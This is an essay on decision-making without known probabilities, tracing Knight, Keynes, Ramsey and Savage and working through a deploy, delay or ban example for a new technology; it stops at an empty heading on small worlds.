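# Decision-making without known probabilities, from Keynes and Knight to AI risk

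## Choosing with and without probabilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on something the chooser does not know. The standard method is to give each possibility a probability, weight the value of each result by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. This works well in roulette and life insurance, where the probabilities come from counting the possible outcomes or from long records. It is much less clear what to do when nobody can provide the probabilities, or when competent people draw very different ones from the same evidence.

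The economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight both wrote about the difficulty of making decisions without known probabilities in books published in 1921, and later authors devised rules for choosing without probabilities. The difficulty is greatest for large dangers with few or no past cases, such as nuclear war, an accident at a particle collider, and a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence.

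### Acts, states and outcomes

In *Decision Theory* (1994), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduces the basic terms with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. An act is something the chooser can do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. A state is a way the world may turn out that affects the result but that the chooser can't control, here rain or no rain. An outcome is what follows from one act in one state, such as dry clothes and a heavy suitcase. A decision table has a row for each act, a column for each state and an outcome in every cell.

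The acts must be mutually exclusive. If someone choosing between a morning lecture and an evening concert could go to both, then going to both is a third act. Johanna Thoma writes in *Decision Theory* that the states must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them is true.

Real decisions seldom fit neatly into a table. Thoma's own example is whether to live on a boat for a year, with two possible states, that the boat is seaworthy or that it isn't. She then calls her table "hopelessly underspecified", because it omits how much money she would have that year, which also matters. Any table small enough to use leaves things out. One test of a small table, which Thoma takes from the philosopher James M. Joyce, is whether the chooser has good reason to believe that the full table would lead to the same choice.

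### Utility, probability and expected utility

Utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome, and it is not the same as money. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is one gold coin if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a coin to the average winnings (1/2 × 1, then 1/4 × 2, then 1/8 × 4), so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would stake a fortune on a single game. Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many, which Hansson describes as still the conventional answer.

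A person's utilities can be measured by their choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes are meaningful.

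A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Odds express the same thing as the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 is therefore odds of 1 to 4, which a bookmaker would quote as "4 to 1 against".

The expected utility of an act is the utility of each of its outcomes multiplied by the probability of that outcome, all added together:

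expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Hansson assigns a utility of 15 to carrying the umbrella in any weather, 18 to walking without it on a dry day, and 0 to getting soaked. If the probability of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is higher than 15. If the probability is 0.5, the expected utility falls to 9, so taking the umbrella is better. Taking it becomes the better choice once the probability of rain exceeds one in six. The utilities are the same throughout, so the change in probability alone reverses the choice.

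There is a good practical reason to take an average when decisions come in large numbers. In Hansson's example, a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance variations largely even out over so many accidents, so the option with fewer expected deaths really will save about a hundred people a year. Now suppose someone faces a one-time choice between a 0.001 probability of an event that kills fifty people and a 0.1 probability of an event that kills one. The first option has half the expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but they cannot know that picking it will mean fewer deaths.

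One reply is to treat the single choice as part of a policy covering many similar choices, and Hansson accepts this for matters such as the regulation of chemicals. The reply fails for a nuclear war or a comparable threat to human life, because no series of other decisions could make up for the loss. A second defence derives the rule from requirements of consistency among a person's preferences, so it doesn't depend on a long run of choices. Both defences leave open how the chooser obtains the probabilities.

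### Four situations

On a roulette wheel with 37 equal pockets, the probability of any one number is 1/37. Everyone who accepts that the wheel is fair gets the same figure, and anyone who doubts it can test it by recording a few thousand spins. Life insurers estimate probabilities from the deaths of large numbers of similar people, and these figures can also be agreed on and checked.

The horses in a race differ and the race is run only once, so a bettor cannot work out the probabilities from symmetry or repetition. One bettor studies past results, the ground and the jockeys and concludes that a certain horse has a one in five chance of winning. Another studies the same material and concludes that the chance is one in three. The race will not settle their disagreement, because a win or a loss is compatible with both figures. Good statistics help but do not remove the need for judgement. The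 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer who has full weather records for the region but must still decide how far to trust them and whether they apply to the day of the climb.

We can check a long series of such judgements for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if nine-tenths of the statements to which they give a probability of 0.9 turn out true, half of those to which they give 0.5, and so on. Hansson reports that bookmakers and professional weather forecasters pass this test and that most other experts who have taken it do not. Physicians were too confident in their own diagnoses, and geotechnical engineers were too confident in their estimates of the strength of a clay foundation. In one careful study of predictions about public events, the participants' confidence rose from 0.5 to 1.0 while the share of correct predictions rose only from 0.5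 to 0.75. Bookmakers and weather forecasters repeatedly learn within days whether they were right, but someone estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster gets no such feedback.

Sometimes the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Hansson gives the example of saying that the probability of a major earthquake in some area within twenty years is between 5 and 20 per cent. The evidence rules out figures outside that range but is not enough to pick one inside it. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, compare two people about to toss a coin. One has already tossed it 1,000 times and is confident that it is fair, so she can give heads a probability of one-half. The other knows nothing about the coin's bias. He could also choose one-half, but he may reasonably feel unable to settle on that figure and treat every probability of heads as admissible. If both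 use one-half, the calculation will not show how much less he knows about the coin.

In all three of these situations the chooser has a full list of what might happen, but often no such list exists. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Katie Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who is considering releasing a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist's table lists only two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. It omits the possibility that the moth eats native plants instead and becomes a pest itself. The list of acts is also incomplete, since a targeted chemical might have removed the cactus at less risk. The example is based on an Australian release in the 1920s that succeeded, though other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly.

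A possibility that people did not consider can also support the choice they made. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some saw importing coal as a workable alternative. The builders did not consider coal's effect on the climate, so they were unaware of one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower, as Steele and Stefánsson observe.

Adding a column headed "something else" formally completes the list, but someone then has to assign utilities to outcomes that nobody has described and a probability to the column. Bradley and Drechsler argue more generally that other kinds of uncertainty can often be turned into uncertainty about which state is the true one, but that the resulting uncertainty is more severe.

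Treating every unimagined disaster as a reason for caution does not work either. Raising pensions might lead to nuclear war through some unknown chain of events, but so might not raising them, and Hansson sees no reason to give one chain more attention than the other. By contrast, introducing a new species of earthworm to displace the common one could have far more unforeseen effects than leaving the soil alone. He makes such an asymmetry a necessary but not sufficient condition for taking unknown possibilities seriously. He also considers whether the thing is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system in balance.

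Caution can prevent people from learning whether a danger is real. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed form of water that might spread until it had replaced all the natural water on earth. Researchers soon showed that there is no such substance, but they might never have found this out if they had heeded the warning.

These cases divide mainly into risk, where the probabilities are known or can be measured, and wider uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't support any single probability. The second is also called Knightian, radical or deep uncertainty. A further case is unawareness, where there are possible outcomes or theories that nobody has thought of. Whether a horse race counts as risk or uncertainty depends on how much one trusts the person judging the probabilities, and much of the argument since 1921 has been about how far to trust such judgments.

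The terminology is confusing because authors use the same words differently. Luce and Raiffa's textbook (1957), which Hansson quotes, reserves "uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Hansson calls that "ignorance", and Thoma applies "uncertainty" to every case short of certainty. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the American research institute RAND includes under "deep uncertainty" cases where experts cannot agree on how to value the outcomes, which is not a matter of probability.

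### Deploy, delay or ban

Suppose a new technology is either safe or harmful, and nobody yet knows which. A government must choose whether to allow its use now, delay it for testing, or ban it. The payoffs below are utilities invented for illustration.

| Act | Technology is safe | Technology is harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 100 | −1000 |
| Delay and test | 70 | −90 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

A ban leaves things as they are in either state, so it is a convenient zero point. Delay gives up 30 units of benefit if the technology is safe, but limits the loss to 90 instead of 1,000 if it is harmful. In terms of gambles, the figure of −1000 means that a government with these utilities would choose immediate deployment over a ban as long as the probability of harm was below one in eleven.

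Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is safe. Deploying it has an expected utility of 100(1 − p) − 1000p, or 100 − 1100p. Delaying it has an expected utility of 70(1 − p) − 90p, or 70 − 160p. Banning it has an expected utility of 0 whatever p is.

| Act | Expected utility | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 100 − 1100p | 78 | 45 | −450 |
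| Delay and test | 70 − 160p | 66.8 | 62 | −10 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying and delaying are equally good when 100 − 1100p = 70 − 160p, which gives a p of about 0.032. Delaying and banning are equally good when 70 − 160p = 0, which gives p = 0.4375. So deploying is best when p is below about 0.032, delaying is best between the two values, and a ban is best above 0.4375.

Odds give the same thresholds with less algebra. Choosing deployment over delay gains 30 if the technology is safe and loses 910 if it is harmful, so deployment is better only when the odds of harm are below 30 to 910, or roughly 1 to 30. Choosing delay over a ban gains 70 if the technology is safe and loses 90 if it is harmful, so delay is better only when the odds of harm are below 7 to 9.

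The government should deploy at p = 0.02 and delay at p = 0.05. Two advisers who gave these estimates might think they more or less agreed, since both are small chances. The choice is so sensitive to p in this range because each extra percentage point lowers the value of deploying by 11 units and the value of delaying by only 1.6. Precision hardly matters elsewhere on the scale. For example, a government that knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.4 should delay, because delay is best throughout that range.

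But suppose all the available evidence shows only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.30. Deploying is best at the bottom of that range and delaying is best at the top, and the evidence does not single out any value in between. Or suppose nobody can say anything about p, so each of the three acts is best for some possible value. What should the government do in each case?

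## Keynes and Knight separate risk from uncertainty, 1921 to 1937

Knight and Keynes both asked when evidence is enough to determine a probability such as p, but for different reasons. Knight, an American economist, wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Keynes wanted to extend logic to arguments that support a conclusion without proving it. Neither offered a rule for choosing an act in every case, but each explained why a government might have no single value of p to calculate with.

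### Why businesses make profits

In economic theory, competition tends to remove profit. If a product sells for more than it costs to make, other firms start making it too, until the price falls to the cost. The cost includes the normal payments for labour, land and capital, and profit is whatever remains. Yet some real firms make profits, and others make losses. Some economists explained profit as a reward for taking risks. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, replied that people use "risk" for two different things, only one of which can produce profit.

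One of Knight's examples is the bursting of champagne bottles. No producer knows which bottles will burst, but the share that burst is practically constant. If 1,000 bottles cost £1,000 to produce and 100 of them always burst, each of the remaining 900 has cost about £1.11, and competition brings the price to that level. The breakages raise the price of champagne without making anyone a profit. People who own too few buildings to average out their own fire losses can also turn their risk into a fixed cost, by paying an insurance premium instead of facing a small chance of a ruinous loss.

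Profit comes from what people can neither foresee nor average out. Change produces no profit if people can foresee it and allow for it in the prices they pay. An entrepreneur agrees to pay fixed wages, rents and interest before knowing what the product will sell for, and keeps whatever is left over. Entrepreneurs make a profit if they judge the future better than their competitors, and a loss if they judge it worse.

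### Three kinds of probability judgement

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. An a priori probability comes from calculation alone. Knight thought it "merely ridiculous" to throw a perfect die a few hundred thousand times to find the probability of each face. A statistical probability comes from records, such as an insurer's count of past fires in similar buildings.

The reliability of a statistical probability depends on how similar the grouped cases are. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States, but this doesn't show that the Philippines had a healthier climate, because the population at home included people of every age and occupation. Insurers therefore divide their cases into smaller, more uniform groups, then use judgement to adjust for whatever is special about a particular building.

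When there is no useful group of similar cases, the chooser has only an estimate. Knight gave the example of a manufacturer considering a large addition to a factory. The manufacturer can calculate some of the costs, but the outcome depends on a combination of circumstances with few or no close precedents. He still forms an opinion about how the plan will turn out, and often a second opinion about how far to trust the first. He may even express this confidence as a fraction between 0 and 1. Knight agreed to call such a fraction a probability only because the usage was too common to resist, and he thought it "fatally misleading" to treat the fraction as an objective chance of being right.

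The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Knight wrote that there are "all gradations" between a uniform group of insured lives and a wholly unique judgement, and that neither extreme occurs in practice. Someone could count how many past factory extensions had succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer relying on the count. Someone could also group one person's past judgements and see how often they were right, as a calibration test does. Knight thought businesses do this informally when they choose managers and set their pay.

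Knight's definition of a priori probability requires only that the cases be alike, but the possible outcomes must also be equally likely. Runde pointed out this gap in 1998, and Gerrard describes it in *The Road Less Travelled* (2022). The throws of a loaded die are all alike, but nobody can calculate the probability of a six without throwing the die many times.

### Why nobody insures a business decision

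An insurer needs a group of similar cases to set a fair premium, and the manufacturer's decision belongs to no such group. Knight thought this was only part of the explanation. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, insured businesses against the postponement of a coronation and guaranteed the weather in places with no weather records. They were largely guessing, but the errors in competent guesses about unrelated matters tend to offset one another, and the premiums covered the losses.

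The other obstacle is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. A manufacturer insured against bad decisions would have less reason to make good ones, and an outsider could hardly tell whether a failed decision had been careless. Decision-makers can still pool their decisions inside a single firm. In a company that makes hundreds of decisions, some good guesses will make up for bad ones. Knight considered this an important cause of the growth of large firms.

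All these methods depend on having many cases. In a single case, Knight thought people would act the same way under measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, because they feel towards their own estimate as they do towards any other probability. He added that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a decision as isolated, unless a whole fortune or a life depends on it. Knight's distinction helps to explain why nobody insures a business decision, but it does not show that anyone should choose differently when a probability is an estimate rather than a measured frequency.

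### Probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) argued that a statement is probable only in relation to some body of evidence, just as a place is "three miles away" only from some starting point. He wrote a/h for the probability of a conclusion a on evidence h. In his view, how much belief the evidence justifies is a matter of logic, not opinion. New evidence gives the conclusion a new probability, but the old probability is still correct for the old evidence.

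For Keynes, a probability is unknown only when someone has the evidence but lacks the skill to see how strongly it supports the conclusion. People often call a probability unknown when they need more information to arrive at a figure, but he thought that information would give them a different probability rather than reveal the earlier one. Broad (1922), in *J. M. Keynes, A Treatise on Probability*, had few serious criticisms of this theory, but the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey attacked it in 1926.

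### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes used the premiums quoted at Lloyd's to argue that not every probability has a number, even though underwriters there would quote on practically anything. In August 1912 they quoted 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the US presidential election, 30 per cent against Taft and 20 per cent against Roosevelt. A broker who insured £100 against each of the three would collect £110 and pay out £100, making a profit even if the figures were poor estimates. When the ship *Waratah* disappeared in South African waters, the rates for reinsuring it moved between 75 and 83 per cent as time passed, search ships left port and wreckage turned up. Keynes doubted that the evidence could fix such figures except within wide limits.

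The courts faced the same problem. The *Daily Express* ran a beauty contest in which 50 finalists competed for 12 prizes, and one finalist sued in 1911 because the organisers had not given her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final selection. An appeal judge reasoned that the average chance of a prize was about one in four and that a jury could put a value on it. Keynes called this rough justice. To get a number, the judge had to leave out two known facts. The finalist had come first in her district, which made her chance better than some of the others', and the result depended on one man's taste.

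Another way to get a numerical probability is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no known reason to favour one over another. Keynes showed that it can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone knows only that a kilogram of a substance has a volume between 1 and 3 litres. By the principle, the volume is as likely to be below 2 as above it. The density is one divided by the volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1 and is as likely to be below 2/3 as above it. But a density of 2/3 corresponds to a volume of 1.5, so the volume is also as likely to be below 1.5 as above it. The two results are incompatible, and there is no reason in the evidence to start from volume instead of density. Keynes kept the principle only under further conditions.

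Probabilities without numbers can still be larger or smaller than one another. If a painting has marks characteristic of a certain artist, it is more probable that he painted it, but nobody can say by how much. In other cases even a ranking is impossible. Keynes imagined three sets of experiments, each meant to establish a general law. The first set was the largest, the second varied the conditions most carefully, and the third was meant to support a law of wider scope. He asked which law was the most probable and could see no answer.

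Keynes compared ranking probabilities to ranking books by similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco or one in red calf than one in blue calf. But there may be no answer to whether the blue morocco or the red calf is more like it, because one matches in material and the other in colour. Keynes pictured probabilities as points on several paths that all run from impossibility to certainty. Two points can be ranked only if they lie on the same path. One path carries the ordinary numbers from 0 to 1, and the others can cross it or each other, so a probability with no number of its own may still be less than some number, such as one-half. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order.

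Expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, so it can't be calculated when a probability has no numerical value. Keynes accepted that if one good is larger and another is more probable, there may be no fact about which to pursue, unless people can judge the whole situation directly. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought that rain might be neither more nor less likely than no rain, nor equally likely. In that case, he thought a walker should decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella and waste no time on the debate.

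The advice to choose on a whim is sensible for umbrellas, but less so for the government that knows only that p lies between 0.01 and 0.30. The government could lose about 21 units if it delays when p is 0.01, or 252 units if it deploys when p is 0.30.

### The weight of an argument

Keynes gave an early version of the comparison between the two people tossing a coin, using two urns instead. One urn is known to contain black and white balls in equal numbers. The proportion in a second urn is unknown, and each ball in it is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one-half in both cases, but there is more evidence behind that figure for the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the weight of the argument. (Daniel Ellsberg turned similar urns into a test of people's choices in 1961.)

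A new piece of relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight, and it adds the same amount to the arguments for and against the conclusion. Like probabilities, weights cannot always be ranked. The ranking is clear when two arguments have the same conclusion and one includes all the evidence for the other and more.

More weight does not always mean a narrower range of likely answers. In one of Keynes's examples, a quantity could be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence then shows that it must be 5, 8 or 9. The weight has increased, but ruling out 6 and 7 can leave the remaining possibilities more spread out than before. In scientific work the range usually narrows as evidence accumulates, so it is easy to confuse greater weight with a narrower range.

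Keynes was unsure whether weight should affect what people do. In one chapter he doubted that the idea had "much practical significance", and in a later one he called the question "highly perplexing". He eventually suggested that, other things being equal, people should prefer the course whose results they know most about and which involves the least "risk". If a good of size A has probability p, its expectation is pA, and he defined its risk as that expectation multiplied by the probability of not getting the good. An even chance of £100 and a one in twenty chance of £1,000 both have an expectation of £50, but the first has a risk of £25 and the second a risk of £47.50.

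He also sketched a coefficient that takes both weight and risk into account:

c = 2pw / ((1 + q)(1 + w))

Here q is 1 − p and w is the weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of a prospect becomes cA instead of pA. The coefficient equals 1 when both p and w are 1, and 0 when either is 0.

The two urns show why Keynes's coefficient is not yet a decision rule. Suppose that a white ball wins £100, and that w is 1 for the urn with known contents and 1/2 for the other. Under the coefficient, a draw from the known urn is worth £33.33 and a draw from the unknown urn £22.22. If the prize on the unknown urn rises to £160, a draw from it is worth £35.56 and becomes the better choice. But the simpler formula pw/(1 + q) agrees with the coefficient when w is 0 or 1, and under it the known urn is still worth £33.33, while the unknown urn is worth £26.67 even with the £160 prize. The choice between the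 urns therefore depends on the formula, and Keynes gave no reason for preferring one. He also gave no method for deciding whether the weight is 1/2 or, say, 0.3.

The coefficient does even worse with harms. Keynes defined A as an amount of good. Applying the same formula to a 0.05 probability of losing 1,000 units gives a loss of about 26 units when w is 1 and only about 17 when w is 1/2. A disaster would matter less because people had studied it less, and with no evidence it would count for nothing. Anyone who wants to be more cautious when evidence is scarce needs a different formula for losses.

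Keynes himself had little confidence in the coefficient. He did not expect a more complicated function of probability to solve the problem, and relied instead on direct judgement of what ought to be done. Two officials who judge the same evidence differently therefore have no procedure for settling their disagreement. Weight still gives them a reason to test the technology before deciding, since Keynes observed that when knowledge is slight but could grow, the best course is often to learn more. He admitted that further inquiry eventually stops being worth the trouble, and that he knew of no clear principle for finding that point.

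### The European war and the price of copper

Keynes (1937) returned to the subject sixteen years after the *Treatise*, in "The General Theory of Employment", an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. He was replying to economists who had commented on his book on unemployment, which has nearly the same title. He complained that earlier theorists had treated the future as if an actuary could calculate it.

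Keynes called a matter "uncertain" when he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. In this sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly so, and the weather is only moderately so.

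People must act despite uncertainty, and Keynes described three ways they do so. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience would justify. They assume that current prices and output reflect a correct view of the future. And because they distrust their own judgement, they copy everyone else, which leads to what Keynes called a conventional judgement.

Because these conventions have so little basis, they can collapse suddenly. Investors who lose confidence want to hold money, although it earns nothing, and will part with it only for a higher rate of interest. The prices of factories and other assets then fall, and firms build fewer of them. Keynes was explaining why investment rises and falls so sharply, not recommending the conventions. An official who followed them would assume that a new technology was about as dangerous as other officials seemed to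 think.

### Comparing the two accounts

For Knight, a probability is measurable when someone can count enough similar cases or calculate it from equal chances. For Keynes, it depends on how far the available evidence supports the conclusion. The two tests can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Keynes mentions that the historian Edward Gibbon calculated his prospects of life from published tables. If a doctor had then examined him, Gibbon's prospects would have been better or worse than the tables implied, and he could no longer have put a precise figure on them. An insurer with thousands of customers could still use the tables profitably, because the group has a measurable death rate, which is what matters for Knight's theory of costs.

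Keynes and Knight also disagree about whether someone can be ignorant of the real probability. Knight described two people in front of an urn, one who knows only that it contains red and black balls and another who knows that there are three red balls for every black one. He was inclined to think that the second person knows the real probability and the first does not, although the first would have to bet as if the chances were equal. In Keynes's theory, a probability is relative to the evidence, so learning the proportions would not show that the first person's earlier probability was wrong.

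Keynes and Knight differed even more in their accounts of confidence. Knight thought a person might multiply the probability of success by the probability that this estimate is correct. Someone who gives a plan a 0.8 chance and is 0.7 sure of that figure would get 0.56, ignoring any chance of success if the estimate is wrong. Keynes rejected the idea that greater weight makes a probability more likely to be the right one. He also wanted to keep the amount of evidence separate from the probability, and a single figure such as 0.56 would hide it.

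Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Dimand argued in 2021 that the followers of Knight and of Keynes could learn from each other but had seldom tried, and Lawson grouped the two men together because, on his reading, each combined belief with experience. Gerrard, who discusses both views, finds some common ground but concludes that the differences, particularly over confidence, rule out any meaningful synthesis. That seems right for a single theory of confidence, since weight cannot both be and not be a probability. But people can still use both tests in practice, by asking whether there are similar cases to count and then what else they know about the case at hand.

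Knight's theory of uncertainty had less influence than his account of perfect competition. According to Bhide's *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, George Stigler, a Nobel laureate who had studied under Knight, called Knight's definition of competition enormously influential but thought the part on uncertainty lacked structure. Gerrard recounts Yu's 2002 argument that the Chicago school, which Knight is said to have founded, had lost his main ideas, while the rival Austrian school had kept them.

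Economists usually summarise Knight as having separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Köhn (2017), in *The Origin of Profit*, objects that this leaves out important parts of Knight's theory. The summary is close to Knight's own wording, but it can mislead. The manufacturer in Knight's example does form a probability, but has no group of similar cases to check it against. Knight even offered "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty.

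Townsend et al. (2024) propose a different reading, in which true uncertainty is about what is possible at all. This would bring it close to unawareness. Knight did mention events so revolutionary that nobody could call it an error of judgement not to expect them, but he added them to his list only "for completeness". His main example is a factory extension, whose possible results are familiar but have unknown probabilities.

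Keynes's "We simply do not know" meant that nobody could calculate a probability, which is a weaker claim than that none exists. The *Treatise* had already allowed for probabilities that have no number but can sometimes be ranked. On that view, someone in 1937 who could not put a number on the probability of a European war could still have been right to think war more probable after fresh news of rearmament.

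## Ramsey, Savage and Wald, 1926 to 1954

Keynes had argued that some probabilities have no numerical value. Some theorists replied that people who choose consistently already act on numerical probabilities, even if they cannot state them. Others accepted that there might be no probability to use and devised rules for choosing without one.

### Measuring belief by betting

Ramsey (1922) reviewed Keynes's *Treatise* while still an undergraduate. Keynes assumed that a logical relation of probability holds between any two self-consistent statements. Ramsey's counterexample was the pair "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". The second gives no reason to believe or doubt the first. Giving the first a probability of one-half leads to contradictions, since the carpet could as easily be red or green and three colours cannot each have a probability of one-half. Keynes would have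 concluded that this probability has no number, but Ramsey concluded that no probability relation holds between the two statements, so such cases are not evidence for probabilities without numbers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey also denied that people can perceive the relations Keynes described. This is a serious objection because Keynes relied on direct judgement of these relations.

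In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which a person's bets can reveal. Someone who would pay up to £30 for a ticket worth £100 if a new technology is harmful has a degree of belief in harm of roughly 0.3, though not exactly, because money is not the same as utility.

Ramsey therefore measured beliefs and utilities together. He began with a statement whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a stranger's coin landed heads. Suppose the person prefers a holiday to a day's work, but does not mind whether heads brings the holiday and tails the work, or the reverse. They must then believe in heads to degree one-half. Gambles on this coin can place other outcomes on a scale of utility, and the scale can then measure other beliefs. For example, a gamble might give 100 units of utility if a technology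 is harmful and 0 if it is safe. Someone who is indifferent between this gamble and a certain 30 units believes to degree 0.3 that the technology is harmful.

Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability expose a person to a set of bets that must lose money overall. Philosophers now call such a set a Dutch book. Suppose a minister will pay £40 for a ticket worth £100 if the technology is harmful, and £70 for a ticket worth £100 if it is safe. If a bookmaker sells the minister both, the minister pays £110 and gets back £100 in either case.

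| Minister's bet | Technology is harmful | Technology is safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buys the ticket on harm for £40 | +£60 | −£40 |
| Buys the ticket on safety for £70 | −£70 | +£30 |
| Total | −£10 | −£10 |

The minister has paid £110 for two tickets, and exactly one of them will pay £100. If the prices were £30 and £60, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the minister, who would collect £90 and have to pay out £100. The minister avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to £100, just as the probabilities of harm and safety must add up to 1. Similar sets of bets guarantee a loss to anyone whose prices break the other rules of probability.

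The argument tests only whether beliefs are consistent. Someone who sets prices of £1 and £99 is as safe from a Dutch book as someone who sets prices of £99 and £1, although at least one of them must be badly wrong about the technology. Ramsey therefore called the logic of consistency a "lesser logic" and separated it from a larger logic that would judge whether beliefs are reasonable.

### One price for buying and selling

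When the prices were £30 and £60, the bookmaker could profit only because the minister would buy or sell each ticket at the same price. People who know little about a bet often ask more to sell it than they would pay to buy it. Suppose the minister has the following prices instead.

| Ticket worth £100 | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
|---|---:|---:|
| If the technology is harmful | £30 | £45 |
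| If the technology is safe | £55 | £70 |

The minister would pay at most £85 for both tickets and collect £100, or sell both for at least £115 and pay out £100, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from these prices. Yet the prices fit a range of probabilities of harm, from 0.30 to 0.45, rather than a single one. At £40, the minister would neither buy nor sell the ticket on harm.

For the same reason, the underwriters at Lloyd's were in no danger of a Dutch book in 1912, although their quotations on the election added up to 110 per cent. They were selling insurance at those prices and did not offer to buy it.

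Someone who must quote one price for both sides of a bet has to choose one number. The betting argument shows that the number should obey the rules of probability, but it doesn't show that anyone must quote such a price. A government whose evidence puts the probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.30 can be consistent without choosing a figure inside that range. From 1950 the British statistician I. J. Good developed a theory for such ranges.

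### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage wanted a foundation for probability that did not depend on bets for money. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, begins with a person's preferences between acts.

Savage's central requirement is the sure-thing principle. A businessman is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. More generally, a person who would not prefer one act to another if some event happened, and would not prefer it if the event did not happen, should not prefer it before knowing whether the event will happen.

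To use the principle in proofs, Savage turned it into a condition on preferences. If two acts have the same outcome whenever the Democrat wins, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them. Replacing it with some other shared outcome, however good or bad, must leave the preference as it was. (In 1961 Ellsberg described choices between bets on coloured balls in which many people break this condition.)

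There are seven postulates, including the sure-thing principle. The person must be able to rank any two acts, and the rankings must be transitive, so that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Preferences between outcomes must not depend on which event has occurred. Someone who would rather win a small prize if it rains than if it snows must have the same preference when the prize is large. The person must prefer at least one act to another, since otherwise there would be nothing to measure. Of the last two postulates, one allows the world to be divided into events of very small probability, and the other extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

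By the theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven postulates ranks acts as if by expected utility. These preferences determine a unique set of probabilities and a utility scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. The probabilities come from comparisons between bets. Suppose an official can choose between a prize if the technology is harmful and the same prize if one of their tickets wins a fair 100-ticket lottery. If the official prefers the bet on harm to four tickets, but prefers six tickets to the bet on harm, their probability of harm is between 0.04 and 0.06.

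The postulates also imply that no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Savage thought that nobody who would cross the street to greet a friend treats their own death that way. He and the mathematician Peter Fishburn later discovered, to Savage's surprise, that the postulates require all utilities to lie between an upper and a lower limit.

The theorem does not determine which probability the government should use. Two officials could both satisfy every postulate, one putting the probability of harm at 0.02 and the other at 0.05, and so make different choices. Savage accepted this. He doubted that reasoning alone could bring people with the same information to agree, and he called the probabilities in his theory personal.

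Savage also acknowledged how little people know of their own probabilities. His postulates imply that he could work out his probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he admitted that he could do so only roughly. That imprecision matters for a government that would deploy at a probability of 0.03 and delay at 0.035. The postulates imply such precision largely because they require a person to be able to rank any two acts, which has the same effect as requiring a single price for buying and selling. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts go unranked, but guessed that this would be "a blind alley".

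Economists adopted the theory quickly. Zappia (2022), in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, attributes much of this to Savage's close connection with the Cowles Commission, a research group that promoted mathematical methods in economics. Once every uncertain event had a personal probability, economists could analyse Knight's uncertainty the same way as risk.

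### Small worlds

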